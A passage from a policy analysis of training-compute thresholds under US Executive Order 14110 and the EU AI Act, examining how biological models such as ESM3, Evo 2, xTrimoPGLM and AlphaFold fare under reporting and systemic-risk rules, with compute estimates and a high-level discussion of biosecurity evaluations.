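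Some companies reported while the order was in force. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it had collected information through its January survey and planned to exempt companies that had answered in full from reporting the same activities again. It is unclear whether any of them reported a model above either threshold, because the survey also went to companies that were only planning such models and BIS treated the answers as confidential. Its estimate of zero to fifteen companies leaves open the possibility that there were none.

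ESM3 was the obvious candidate for a report under the biological threshold because it used at least ten times that much compute. In its account of the model, Biohub says the developers committed to keeping government informed, but it does not mention a report to Commerce. The developers may have filed one confidentially.

### What a protein laboratory would have lost

Suppose that in 2024 a university group trained a harmless protein model with slightly more than 10²³ FLOP. Section 4.2 would not have stopped or delayed the project, and any medical research that depended on the model could have gone ahead. The group would not have needed permission to start training, and it could have published the model's parameters online, as the developers of most biological models do. The order required developers to report how they protected their parameters but set no standard for doing so, so the group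 could apparently have reported that anyone could download them.

The loss would have been staff time. If the separate biological survey had taken as long as BIS estimated for other models, and staff time cost $60 an hour, reporting would have cost the group about $20,000 a year, more than a quarter of the $70,000 it would have spent on renting chips. The same paperwork would have added about 0.03% to the cost of a $70 million training run. The biological survey might have been much shorter, but any fixed amount of paperwork takes a larger share of a small project's budget.

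A university could not have counted on being exempt, either. The order applied to "companies", but BIS proposed to define a company as any organised group of people and gave academic institutions and research centres as examples.

The proposed timetable would also have been hard for a university to follow if BIS had extended it to biology. A hundred A100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would reach 10²³ FLOP in about three months, so a group could plan and finish a training run between two quarterly notices. To comply, it would have had to predict six months ahead which experiments it would run. The seven quarterly confirmations afterwards could have continued past the end of the contract of the researcher who trained the model. A large AI company has lawyers and security engineers to handle such requests, but at a university that same researcher might have to handle them and ask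 the computing centre how it protects its machines.

A group that had run no tests could have answered the questions about red-teaming quickly, because it had no results to report. But the government would have learned only that the model existed, who held it and how well they protected it. *AI and Biosecurity* finds that model developers lack the expertise to assess these risks, so many reports from biology laboratories might have contained only this information. Such reports could still have helped officials choose a few models to examine more closely.

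Laboratories had more reason to worry about the rules that might follow the reporting requirement. In the Federal Register text, Biden asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate the training, deployment, publication or use of AI models that might help people make weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations. If the government had turned these recommendations into rules, it might well have applied them first to the biological models already above 10²³ FLOP. Laboratories with models above that threshold could then have had to pass a safety evaluation before publishing their work, even though the threshold had been chosen for reporting and without explanation.

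## Research models above the thresholds: ESM3, Evo 2 and general-purpose systems

A threshold of 10²³ FLOP catches the protein models xTrimoPGLM-100B and ESM3 and the DNA model Evo 2. Training each one took several times the compute that triggered a report for biological models under Executive Order 14110.

| Model | Developer and year | Training data | Training compute | Multiple of 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
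| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Tsinghua University and BioMap, 2023 | 1 trillion protein tokens | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 |
| ESM3, largest version | EvolutionaryScale, 2024 | 771 billion unique tokens of protein sequence, structure and function | 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 11 |
| Evo 2, largest version | Arc Institute, Nvidia and several universities, 2025 | 9.3 trillion letters of DNA | 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 22 |

None of these models comes near the thresholds for models in general. Evo 2 used less than a quarter of the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about 2% of the American threshold of 10²⁶. In biology, then, complaints about false positives mostly concern the lower threshold for biological models.

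### How much compute they used

Evo 2 reads DNA one letter at a time, so each letter is a token. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the preprint that introduced the model in February 2025, give it 40.3 billion parameters. The 6ND estimate is therefore

6 × (4.03 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is also their own figure. The estimate is a little rough for this model. It leaves out the work of relating distant tokens to one another, and in its last stage of training Evo 2 read passages of up to a million letters. But the team used passages of 8,192 letters or fewer for 7.7 trillion of the 9.3 trillion tokens, and any correction would only raise the total.

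The team also trained a smaller version, which it calls 7B, with 6.5 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, about 6% below the threshold. A developer who applied the order's rule strictly would have reported only the larger version of Evo 2.

The formula underestimates ESM3's training compute if D counts only unique tokens. Multiplying 6 by 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens gives 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports more than twice that. The reported figure implies about 1.8 trillion training tokens in total, so training must have passed through the data more than twice.

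The total for xTrimoPGLM is less certain. A hundred billion parameters and a trillion tokens give 6 × 10²³ FLOP, in line with Epoch AI's estimate. But its developers used 768 A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June 2023, which could have performed 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed, or between 1 and 1.7 × 10²⁴ at a normal utilisation of 30 to 50%. Either the chips were idle for much of that time or the model had more training than the token count suggests. Its developers wrote in July 2023 that training was still continuing, so the published estimate may be too low.

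At the 2024 prices used earlier, renting the chips would have cost roughly $420,000 for xTrimoPGLM (on the lower estimate), $750,000 for ESM3 and $1.6 million for Evo 2. A well-funded institute can afford that, but most university groups can't.

Training compute for the largest biological models has grown more slowly than the field's earlier trend suggested. Epoch AI based its rate of eight- to tenfold a year on models published between 2018 and 2023, excluding the smallest in each year. At that rate, the record would have risen from xTrimoPGLM's level in mid-2023 to more than 10²⁵ FLOP by February 2025. But Evo 2 used less than four times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM, an increase of a little over twofold a year. The comparison is loose because it sets three record-holders against a trend for many models, and xTrimoPGLM was unusually large for its time. Still, it is a reason not to assume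 that biological models will soon reach the thresholds meant for general-purpose systems.

### ESM3 and the new fluorescent protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Protein models learn from amino acid sequences much as language models learn from text. *A Comprehensive Review of Transformer-based language models for Protein Sequence Analysis* (2025) describes xTrimoPGLM as an attempt to combine analysing existing proteins with generating new ones, two jobs that earlier models tended to separate. According to Epoch AI, xTrimoPGLM beats Meta's ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks and shows promise at creating new sequences with valid three-dimensional structures.

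EvolutionaryScale, which developed ESM3, made and tested a protein designed with the model, which is stronger evidence of scientific value than benchmark scores. The company trained ESM3 on protein sequences, structures and functions, starting with data on 2.78 billion natural proteins. Laboratories have determined the structures of relatively few of these, so the team added structures and functions that other software had predicted, along with some synthetic sequences.

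ESM3 learned by filling in randomly hidden parts of protein descriptions, with the hidden share ranging from a little to nearly everything. So a user can give it whatever is known about a desired protein, such as the positions of a few atoms and a keyword for its function, and have it propose the rest.

The team tested this on green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow and which biologists attach to other proteins to track them inside a cell. It is hard to design because its chain has to fold into a barrel, and then some of the atoms inside the barrel have to react with one another to form the part that emits light.

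Biohub describes two rounds of experiments. In the first, the researchers gave ESM3 the structure of a few amino acids at the core of the natural protein, generated candidates and tested 96 of them. (*Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure*, a paper on a rival method, reports 88 designs, about 17 of which fluoresced.) One of the glowing proteins was very unlike anything in nature, but it was 50 times dimmer than natural ones and took a week to start glowing properly, while natural ones take less than a day. The researchers used it as the starting point for another 96 designs. The brightest of those, named esmGFP, glows about as strongly as a natural fluorescent protein, although it differs from the closest known one at 96 of its 229 positions.

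Earlier protein engineers had changed up to about 20% of the sequence, compared with 42% for esmGFP. The "500 million years" in the preprint's title is an estimate of how long natural proteins take to drift that far apart, so it measures how unusual esmGFP is, not how much research time was saved. As a fluorescent protein, esmGFP is a laboratory tool rather than a treatment.

It is also unclear whether producing esmGFP required a model above the threshold. ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, and Biohub does not say which one produced the protein. The two smaller versions were probably below the threshold. To reach 10²³ FLOP, the 7-billion version would have had to process about 2.4 trillion tokens and the 1.4-billion version about 12 trillion, while the largest version processed about 1.8 trillion.

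Hayes and colleagues did find, though, that the largest version of ESM3 solved the hardest design problems more often than smaller versions, especially after further training on examples of good and bad answers. It scored 0.895 out of 1 on a standard test of predicting structure from sequence, compared with 0.865 for ESMFold, an earlier model.

### Evo 2 and disease-causing mutations

Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. Its training data included genomes from bacteria, plants, animals and the viruses that infect bacteria. The only human genome among them was the standard reference genome, and the data had no labels showing which mutations cause disease.

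It can nevertheless estimate whether a mutation is harmful. The researchers have the model score a stretch of normal DNA, then score the same stretch with the mutation in it:

Δ = log p(mutated DNA) − log p(normal DNA)

where p is the probability the model assigns to the sequence. Evolution tends to weed out changes that break something important, so such changes are rare in the training data and Evo 2 finds them improbable. The more negative Δ is, the more likely the mutation is to do damage.

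Brixi and colleagues tested this on ClinVar, a public database of human variants that doctors and laboratories have classified as harmful or benign. On 14,319 single-letter changes in the protein-coding parts of genes, the 40-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 came fourth, behind three more specialised models, and the smaller version came fifth. Evo 2 did better on changes that many of its rivals handle badly or cannot handle. Both versions beat the other models on inserted or deleted letters within the coding parts, and Evo 2 also led on changes outside them.

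Non-coding DNA makes up about 98% of the human genome, and laboratories often leave non-coding variants out of patient reports because they cannot interpret them. If Evo 2's predictions hold up, helping to interpret these variants could be its most useful contribution to medicine.

Evo 2's best-known result concerns BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast cancer. Other scientists had already measured the effects of nearly 4,000 variants in the laboratory. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2's internal representations of these variants to train a small classifier to identify those that disable the gene. On 779 variants held back for testing, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.95, which means it had a 95% chance of ranking a randomly chosen harmful variant above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5.

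That result is impressive, but few genes have so many laboratory measurements to train a classifier on. *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of one gene behind two blood vessel disorders, gives an idea of how Evo 2 performs without such help. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 309 variants with an AUROC of 0.797. On the 39 variants that every competing method could also score, Evo 2 got 0.708, while AlphaMissense, a specialised model from Google DeepMind, got 0.935. Only 11 of the 39 were benign, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large. The title of a commentary on models like Evo 2, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, seems about right.

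Evo 2 can also write DNA. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a progress report from March 2026, describes a project to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The researchers trained the model further on thousands of genomes similar to that of ΦX174, a phage with only 11 genes, then built and tested 285 of the model's designs. Sixteen reproduced and held back the growth of their target bacteria without affecting unrelated strains.

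In another experiment, Evo 2 generated DNA sequences, and two other models selected those likely to be open or closed to the cell's machinery in the right places. This openness affects which genes the cell can use. Collaborators put the sequences into mouse stem cells, and the measured patterns closely matched the predictions (AUROC 0.92 to 0.95). *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of the preprint, includes this result.

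Other groups have already built on Evo 2. One used it to estimate how variants near a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease contribute to risk. Another compressed it into a tool for studying how DNA folds inside the cell, cutting the time and memory needed by a factor of 500. Arc Institute counts more than 100,000 downloads of the Evo 2 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Very few of these users could have trained Evo 2 themselves, and a rule on training would not have required any of them to file a report just for downloading it.

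### What is known about the hazards

Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The exclusion was meant to keep a freely available model from helping anyone design a virus that infects humans.

The team then checked whether the omission had worked. Evo 2 was bad at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses, and its scores for mutations in human viral proteins did not correlate with the mutations' measured effects. When testers tried to make it complete such proteins, the results were close to random. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity specialist at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, provided the safety evaluation. She also co-authored the preprint, so this was not an outside audit.

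These tests cover Evo 2 as released. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task might get around the precaution. Anyone can attempt this because the team published the model's parameters and training code. The phage project shows how much further training can add, but Evo 2's original training data included many phages and no human viruses, so the project's success does not prove that the same approach would work for human viruses.

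Openness also has an advantage, because outsiders can inspect Evo 2's training data and confirm what is missing. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on governing biological AI models, points out that outsiders have no good way to judge a model trained on secret data.

Developers can also try to limit risk through a model's design instead of leaving out data. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models whose training data included human pathogens. It argues that they are still much less risky than Evo because they turn sequences into numbers for analysis and aren't designed to generate new ones. The amount of compute used to train a model doesn't show whether its developers took either precaution.

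Biohub's announcement of ESM3 lists the principles its developers adopted, including a rigorous evaluation of risks before release, but gives no results. The smallest version is free to download for research. The two larger ones are available only through the company's own service, which filters requests.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and ask which ESM3 might make easier. They conclude that it could help with four, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that this is their own judgement, and they did no experiments. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to make much difference to real attacks.

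Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest version of ESM3 because anyone can download it, but they mistakenly credit it with 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure Hayes and colleagues give for the largest version. The smallest version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, almost certainly falls below 10²³ FLOP. If they are right about the danger, a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would produce a false negative by missing the version that anyone can copy, while catching the largest version, which is behind a filter.

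There is even less public evidence for xTrimoPGLM. Its training data included UniRef90, which draws on general protein databases that contain some viral proteins, and Epoch AI mentions no attempt to remove them. In any case, the American order could hardly have compelled a university and a company in China to report.

On this evidence, all three models are useful or promising, and none has been shown to be hazardous. Evo 2 comes closest to being harmless and would probably count as a false positive under a rule that considered only the released model. But the executive order's definition also covered models that are easy to modify for dangerous tasks, and it is undetermined whether Evo 2, ESM3 or xTrimoPGLM meets that test. Critics who present these models as obvious mistakes by the regulator go beyond the evidence, as do people who treat them as weapons.

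*Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a 2025 commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that some biological models deserve the same federal evaluation as the most advanced general-purpose systems, because they might help someone design a pathogen worse than any in nature. But it predicts that only a "very small" number of models will merit this evaluation.

### AlphaFold and research below the line

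AlphaFold 2, the best-known AI model in biology, was trained with far less than 10²³ FLOP. The model, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. Determining a structure in a laboratory is slow and painstaking. Public databases hold about 200,000 structures determined by experiment and more than 200 million predicted by AlphaFold. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

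Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe training it for about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. Each chip has two cores and a peak speed of 123 trillion operations per second. Assuming 40% utilisation, the total is

64 chips × (1.23 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (9.5 × 10⁵ seconds) ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about a thirtieth of the biological threshold. Evo 2 took roughly 750 times as much.

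AlphaFold's influence on medicine is mostly indirect, since a drug still needs years of testing after researchers know the shape of its target. DeepMind set up a separate company, Isomorphic Labs, in 2021 to use the technology for drug discovery. Researchers also adapted AlphaFold 2 to create AlphaMissense, the model that outperformed Evo 2 on single-letter changes in coding DNA.

The earlier ESM models, all trained with less than 10²³ operations, have also been useful in research. Biohub lists work on improving antibodies among their uses. The vaccine maker BioNTech and the AI company InstaDeep adapted one of them to look for dangerous variants of the COVID virus, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. But a small model is not necessarily safe, because one that can recognise which variants are more dangerous has learned something about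 what makes a virus dangerous.

Larger models do have uses in biology. Evo 2 can score inserted or deleted DNA letters, which AlphaMissense cannot. But the 7B version of Evo 2, which is just below the threshold, can also do this, and it ranked only one place behind the full model on ClinVar's single-letter changes. Greater scale helps most clearly in designing new proteins and stretches of DNA. Larger versions of ESM3 solved harder design problems, and the larger Evo 2 was better at completing genes. Design is also what biosecurity specialists worry about most. If a threshold for biological models imposes a real burden, much of it will fall on design work, where both the value and the danger come from the ability to create something new.

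### General-purpose models in the laboratory

Scientists also use models trained mainly on text. These can suggest hypotheses, write analysis software and summarise papers, and with some extra training they can work with proteins too. Epoch AI describes a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that another team trained on questions and answers about proteins, so that users can ask for designs in ordinary language.

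On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and biotechnology depends on them. But a research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

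Both accounts could be true, since Claude may have contributed something after the Copenhagen scientists had done most of the work. But the scientists' account weakens any claim that the discovery depended on a model above a compute threshold. To establish that claim, someone would have to give the same findings to a smaller model and see whether it got as far, or show that the group would not have made the discovery on its own.

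Even if Claude was essential, a threshold would have affected these scientists differently from a laboratory that trains its own model. Anthropic, which trains Claude, would have to file the reports. The Copenhagen group would have no duty under a rule on training compute, though it might still be affected if the rule delayed the model's release or led Anthropic to restrict questions about biology.

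Language models and biological models are getting harder to separate. Hopkins thinks that language models mainly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, while some biological models could also make the worst possible pathogen worse. She adds that language models can now operate biological models directly. A scientist could ask Claude to run a small protein model far below any threshold and interpret the results. Testing either model alone might not reveal the useful or dangerous abilities of the combination.

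### Delayed and abandoned projects

If the 10²³ threshold had held back beneficial research, the effect should be easiest to see in these biological models. EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3 in June 2024, while the executive order was in force. Arc Institute published Evo 2 about a month after President Trump revoked the order, so most of the work must have been done while it still applied. In their accounts of the two models, neither Biohub nor Arc Institute mentions a compute threshold delaying the work or leading to a smaller model.

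The 7B version of Evo 2 fell just below the threshold, but probably not because its developers wanted to avoid reporting. The same team trained the 40B version, which was far above the threshold, so it would have had to file a report anyway.

Successful models are a biased sample, because a laboratory that dropped a project to avoid the paperwork would have had no model to announce and little reason to publicly explain why. The order also required developers only to report information, so their experience is poor evidence of what a permit or a compulsory safety test would do.

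## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union uses a threshold of 10²³ operations to help identify general-purpose models. Executive Order 14110 applied the same number to biological models, but the European Commission applies it in a way that excludes most of them. The AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above a second threshold, 10²⁵ operations, pose systemic risk.

The two numbers differ in legal force. The higher one is in Article 51 of the Act, while the lower one comes from non-binding guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

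### Duties above each threshold

The Act puts its duties on the "provider", usually the organisation that develops a model and releases it under its own name.

| | General-purpose model | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Usual sign | More than 10²³ FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Duties | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; inform companies that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data; appoint a representative in the EU if based elsewhere | All of these, and also notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity |
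| Effect of a free, open-source release | Removes the duties on documentation, information and a representative | None |

The duties in the first column are mostly paperwork. Those in the second amount to a safety programme, in which the provider must assess and reduce the model's risks from the start of the main training run and throughout the model's life. These risks include help with chemical and biological weapons, loss of control over the model and cyberattacks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

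These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For the lower threshold, providers count only the operations that directly update the model's parameters, while for the higher one they also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Neither total includes evaluations or red-teaming, so extra safety testing cannot push a model over a threshold.

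### The test of generality

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't specify how to measure either criterion. A recital, part of the introductory text that explains the law's aims, suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify.

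The Commission turned this into a compute figure. It found that training a billion-parameter model on a lot of data typically takes about 10²³ FLOP, which by the 6ND formula means about 17 trillion tokens. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the final guidelines with the Commission's earlier working paper, notes that the working paper had proposed 10²² FLOP. According to a footnote in the guidelines, the Commission raised the figure because academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of the models behind the lower one only for research, and it decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. At the 2024 prices used earlier, 10²² FLOP costs about $7,000 in chip rental, so the original threshold would have covered ordinary university projects.

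The second condition is that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It added text-to-image and text-to-video models because they can also serve many purposes, though fewer than language models can.

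A model can meet both conditions and still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. Besides the transcription model mentioned earlier, the guidelines give examples of models that read text aloud, sharpen images, repair damaged pictures, compose songs or make sound effects. Each uses 10²⁴ FLOP but falls outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models if it can do only that one job. However, a model that fails the compute or language condition still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of tasks.

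The test of a model's breadth effectively protects harmless scientific models. Providers apply it themselves, so a weather service with a very large forecasting model doesn't have to ask for an exemption or file a report. But a narrow model can also be dangerous. A drug-design model like MegaSyn would fall outside the rules for the same reason as the weather model, however much compute its developer used.

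Many scientists adapt someone else's general-purpose model instead of training their own, and the guidelines exempt most of them from a provider's duties too. Those duties apply only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly $9 million of chip time. Scientists who can't find or estimate the original figure use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The Commission expects few modifications to reach these levels for now. Anyone who exceeds the limit when modifying a general-purpose model without systemic risk has to document only the changes.

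### Research models and commercial release

The Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models from the entire Act if they were developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping, but only until the developer places them on the market.

Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Examples in the guidelines include downloads, online repositories, cloud services and access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The guidelines also count a model as being on the market if a company uses it only internally, but for work that is essential to a product or service it provides to others.

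Suppose a university group trains a language model on medical papers with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. While the group uses it only for its own experiments, the Act's duties don't apply. If the university starts selling hospitals access to it, the model is no longer purely for research, and the duties in the first column of the table begin. They also begin if a spin-off company gives no one else access to the model but uses it to write reports for drug firms.

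A free upload to Hugging Face is harder to classify. The guidelines treat uploading a model to a repository as a way of placing it on the market, and free supply can count. But the Act's definition requires a commercial activity, and a university could argue that it shared the model only for research. The Commission says such questions need case-by-case assessment. A cautious university would therefore want legal advice before publishing, and would bear that cost even if it turned out to have no obligations under the Act.

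A research group's choice of licence can add to its duties under the Act. Many groups allow only non-commercial use of their models, which disqualifies them from the open-source exemption. Letting academics use a model free while charging companies also disqualifies a group. A group that limits its model to researchers may strengthen its claim to the research exclusion, but if that claim fails, it will have more duties than a group that lets everyone use its model. The guidelines allow an open-source licence to forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, so a group can try to prevent misuse without losing the exemption.

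### Rebutting the presumption

A provider whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, or sooner if it already knows that the model will cross. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before they start training. With the notice, a provider may submit arguments that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk.

A provider's most promising argument against the presumption is that its model is not capable enough. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can therefore submit benchmark scores, or forecasts if the model is not yet trained, to show that its model will be less capable than those models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design and training data. The provider bears the burden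 of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold.

A provider can't use planned safeguards to argue that it is exempt from the duty to reduce risks. In the Commission's view, a model still poses a risk even if its provider plans to reduce that risk by filtering out dangerous requests. However, the provider can count the filter towards fulfilling the duty.

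The duties apply while the Commission considers the case, and the guidelines set no deadline for a decision. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft and give it a chance to respond. If it accepts them, the extra duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Even when the presumption is mistaken, the provider therefore has to prepare evidence and meet the full set of duties until the Commission accepts its arguments.

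It is also hard to prove what a model can't do before it exists. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study published by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. They suggest providers could compare the planned model's design with those of existing models.

Rebuttal should become easier as the threshold ages. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice, and that standard rises every year. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been close to the leaders in early 2024, but a similar model notified in late 2026 would probably be well behind them. The procedure could correct some of the false positives that an outdated threshold produces, although each provider would have to make its own case.

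The option to rebut the presumption doesn't help the provider of a model that is both advanced and useful. A vaccine company with such a model can't rebut the presumption by pointing to the lives it would save, because only the model's risks matter. At most, the company can argue for lighter duties, because the guidelines require risk-reduction measures to be proportionate to the risks.

The Commission has been able to rule on rebuttals since August 2025. It is unclear whether any has succeeded. The Commission must protect the confidential information that providers submit, so a case could receive little publicity.

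### Designation and changes to the number

The Act has two ways to catch dangerous models that the threshold misses. The first is designation by the Commission, which can classify a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria.

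Designation can also create false positives, which are slow to fix. A designated provider must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must then offer reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The second way is for the Commission to change the threshold or add benchmarks to it. Article 51(3) lets it do so through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening the whole text. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the threshold is meant to keep identifying the most advanced models as technology improves. It estimates that training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, several times the cost of renting the chips alone.

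Raising or lowering the compute threshold would not affect a biological model that isn't general-purpose, because the Act's systemic-risk category is limited to general-purpose models.

### ESM3 under the Act

The protein-design model ESM3 is an example of how these rules work together. Qureshi and colleagues, whose account of its hazards appears above, want the Act to cover it but conclude that it currently does not, at least in any way that matters.

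If the Act doesn't cover ESM3, the research exclusion probably isn't the reason. Its developers released it under both non-commercial and commercial licences and offer the two larger versions through their online service. That looks like placing a model on the market, and it would be hard to argue that they made the whole family solely for scientific research. The case for excluding the smallest version, which researchers can download for free, is stronger.

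Generality is the real obstacle. The largest version passes the compute condition easily. For the smallest, counting each token in the training data once, the formula gives

6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

which is about a fifteenth of 10²³. Qureshi and colleagues' mistake about this version's compute, noted earlier, doesn't affect their conclusion, since all three versions fail the language condition. ESM3 generates protein sequences and structures, and the guidelines' references to speech and communication suggest that "language" means human language. They also note that the Commission excludes models of physical systems, and even a model that writes song lyrics if it can do little else.

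The text of the Act leaves more room than the guidelines do to treat ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Even the smallest ESM3 has more than a billion parameters, the level mentioned in the recital. The model can invent proteins, predict their structures, find sequences that fit a given structure and label what proteins do. These tasks are distinct but belong to one field, and the Act doesn't specify whether variety within a field is enough to make a model general-purpose. The Commission could classify ESM3 as general-purpose as an exception to its usual test. That would be a strained reading, because another recital gives text, audio, images and video as the typical outputs of general-purpose models.

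If ESM3 did qualify, the largest version would still have only about a tenth of the compute needed for the presumption of systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate it. Qureshi and colleagues find some support for designation in Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs or outputs. A recital also names easier weapons development as a systemic risk. They infer that the legislators were worried about biology but wrote a definition that excludes biological models.

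In these passages, the legislators may instead have been thinking of general-purpose models that can also handle biological sequences, such as a chatbot trained partly on protein databases. If so, the Act is consistent and was never meant to cover specialised tools. Under either reading, a dangerous protein model would be a false negative in Europe, whatever its training compute.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies:

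- the Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3
- it could revise the guidelines to cover models that perform many tasks within one field
- legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a model that is not general-purpose
- the EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on dual-use goods or the proposed Biotech Act

They prefer a combination of the first two, which the Commission could carry out without new legislation.

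Revised guidelines would also cover other research models. The DNA model Evo 2, which performs many tasks within biology, would probably meet the new test. The immediate burden would be modest, since the provider of a model above 10²³ FLOP but without systemic risk must supply little more than documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. An open-source release would require only the copyright policy and the summary.

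Designation would be much more burdensome. The model's provider would have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, and Qureshi and colleagues expect that this would typically require restricting who can use the model. The restriction would come late for the smallest ESM3, which people have been downloading since 2024. Anyone who wants to misuse it can keep an existing copy, while honest researchers who arrive later would have to apply for access. ESM3 also predates August 2025, so its provider would probably have until August 2027 to comply. Designation makes more sense for a future model, before its developers publish the parameters.

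### The Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the systemic-risk threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The views in their study are their own, not the Commission's. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote the two main defences of compute thresholds discussed earlier.

Erben and colleagues argue that how the threshold should change depends on its purpose. It has to fall over time if it is meant to track a fixed level of capability, but rise if it is meant to track the frontier. They choose the frontier and suggest aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think 10²⁵ FLOP now covers too many, including models from earlier generations that probably do not pose systemic risks.

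Their reasoning is partly about the regulator's workload. A proper evaluation takes experts and time, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could evaluate few models well if perhaps hundreds were above the threshold. They also warn that a low threshold could hold back smaller developers, as well as research institutions that want to use their models outside research.

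The threshold would then have to keep moving. If it had started at 10²⁵ when legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023 and risen 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the study's range for growth in training compute, three years later it would have stood at

10²⁵ × 4.5³ ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

By that measure even 10²⁶ would be low by December 2026.

Regulators could tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. It would then update automatically, but developers couldn't be sure which rules would apply to a model they were planning. A leading company could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose about its own training. Erben and colleagues prefer reviews twice a year, supported by a permanent expert body that follows developments in between. Because large training runs take two to six months, they also want regulators to publish the likely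 range of future thresholds, so that a change doesn't surprise developers partway through a run.

The regulator would use test results in these reviews. As in Heim and Koessler's proposal, it would raise the threshold if models above the threshold repeatedly turned out to pose little risk. To do this, it would have to learn something from each model it examines.

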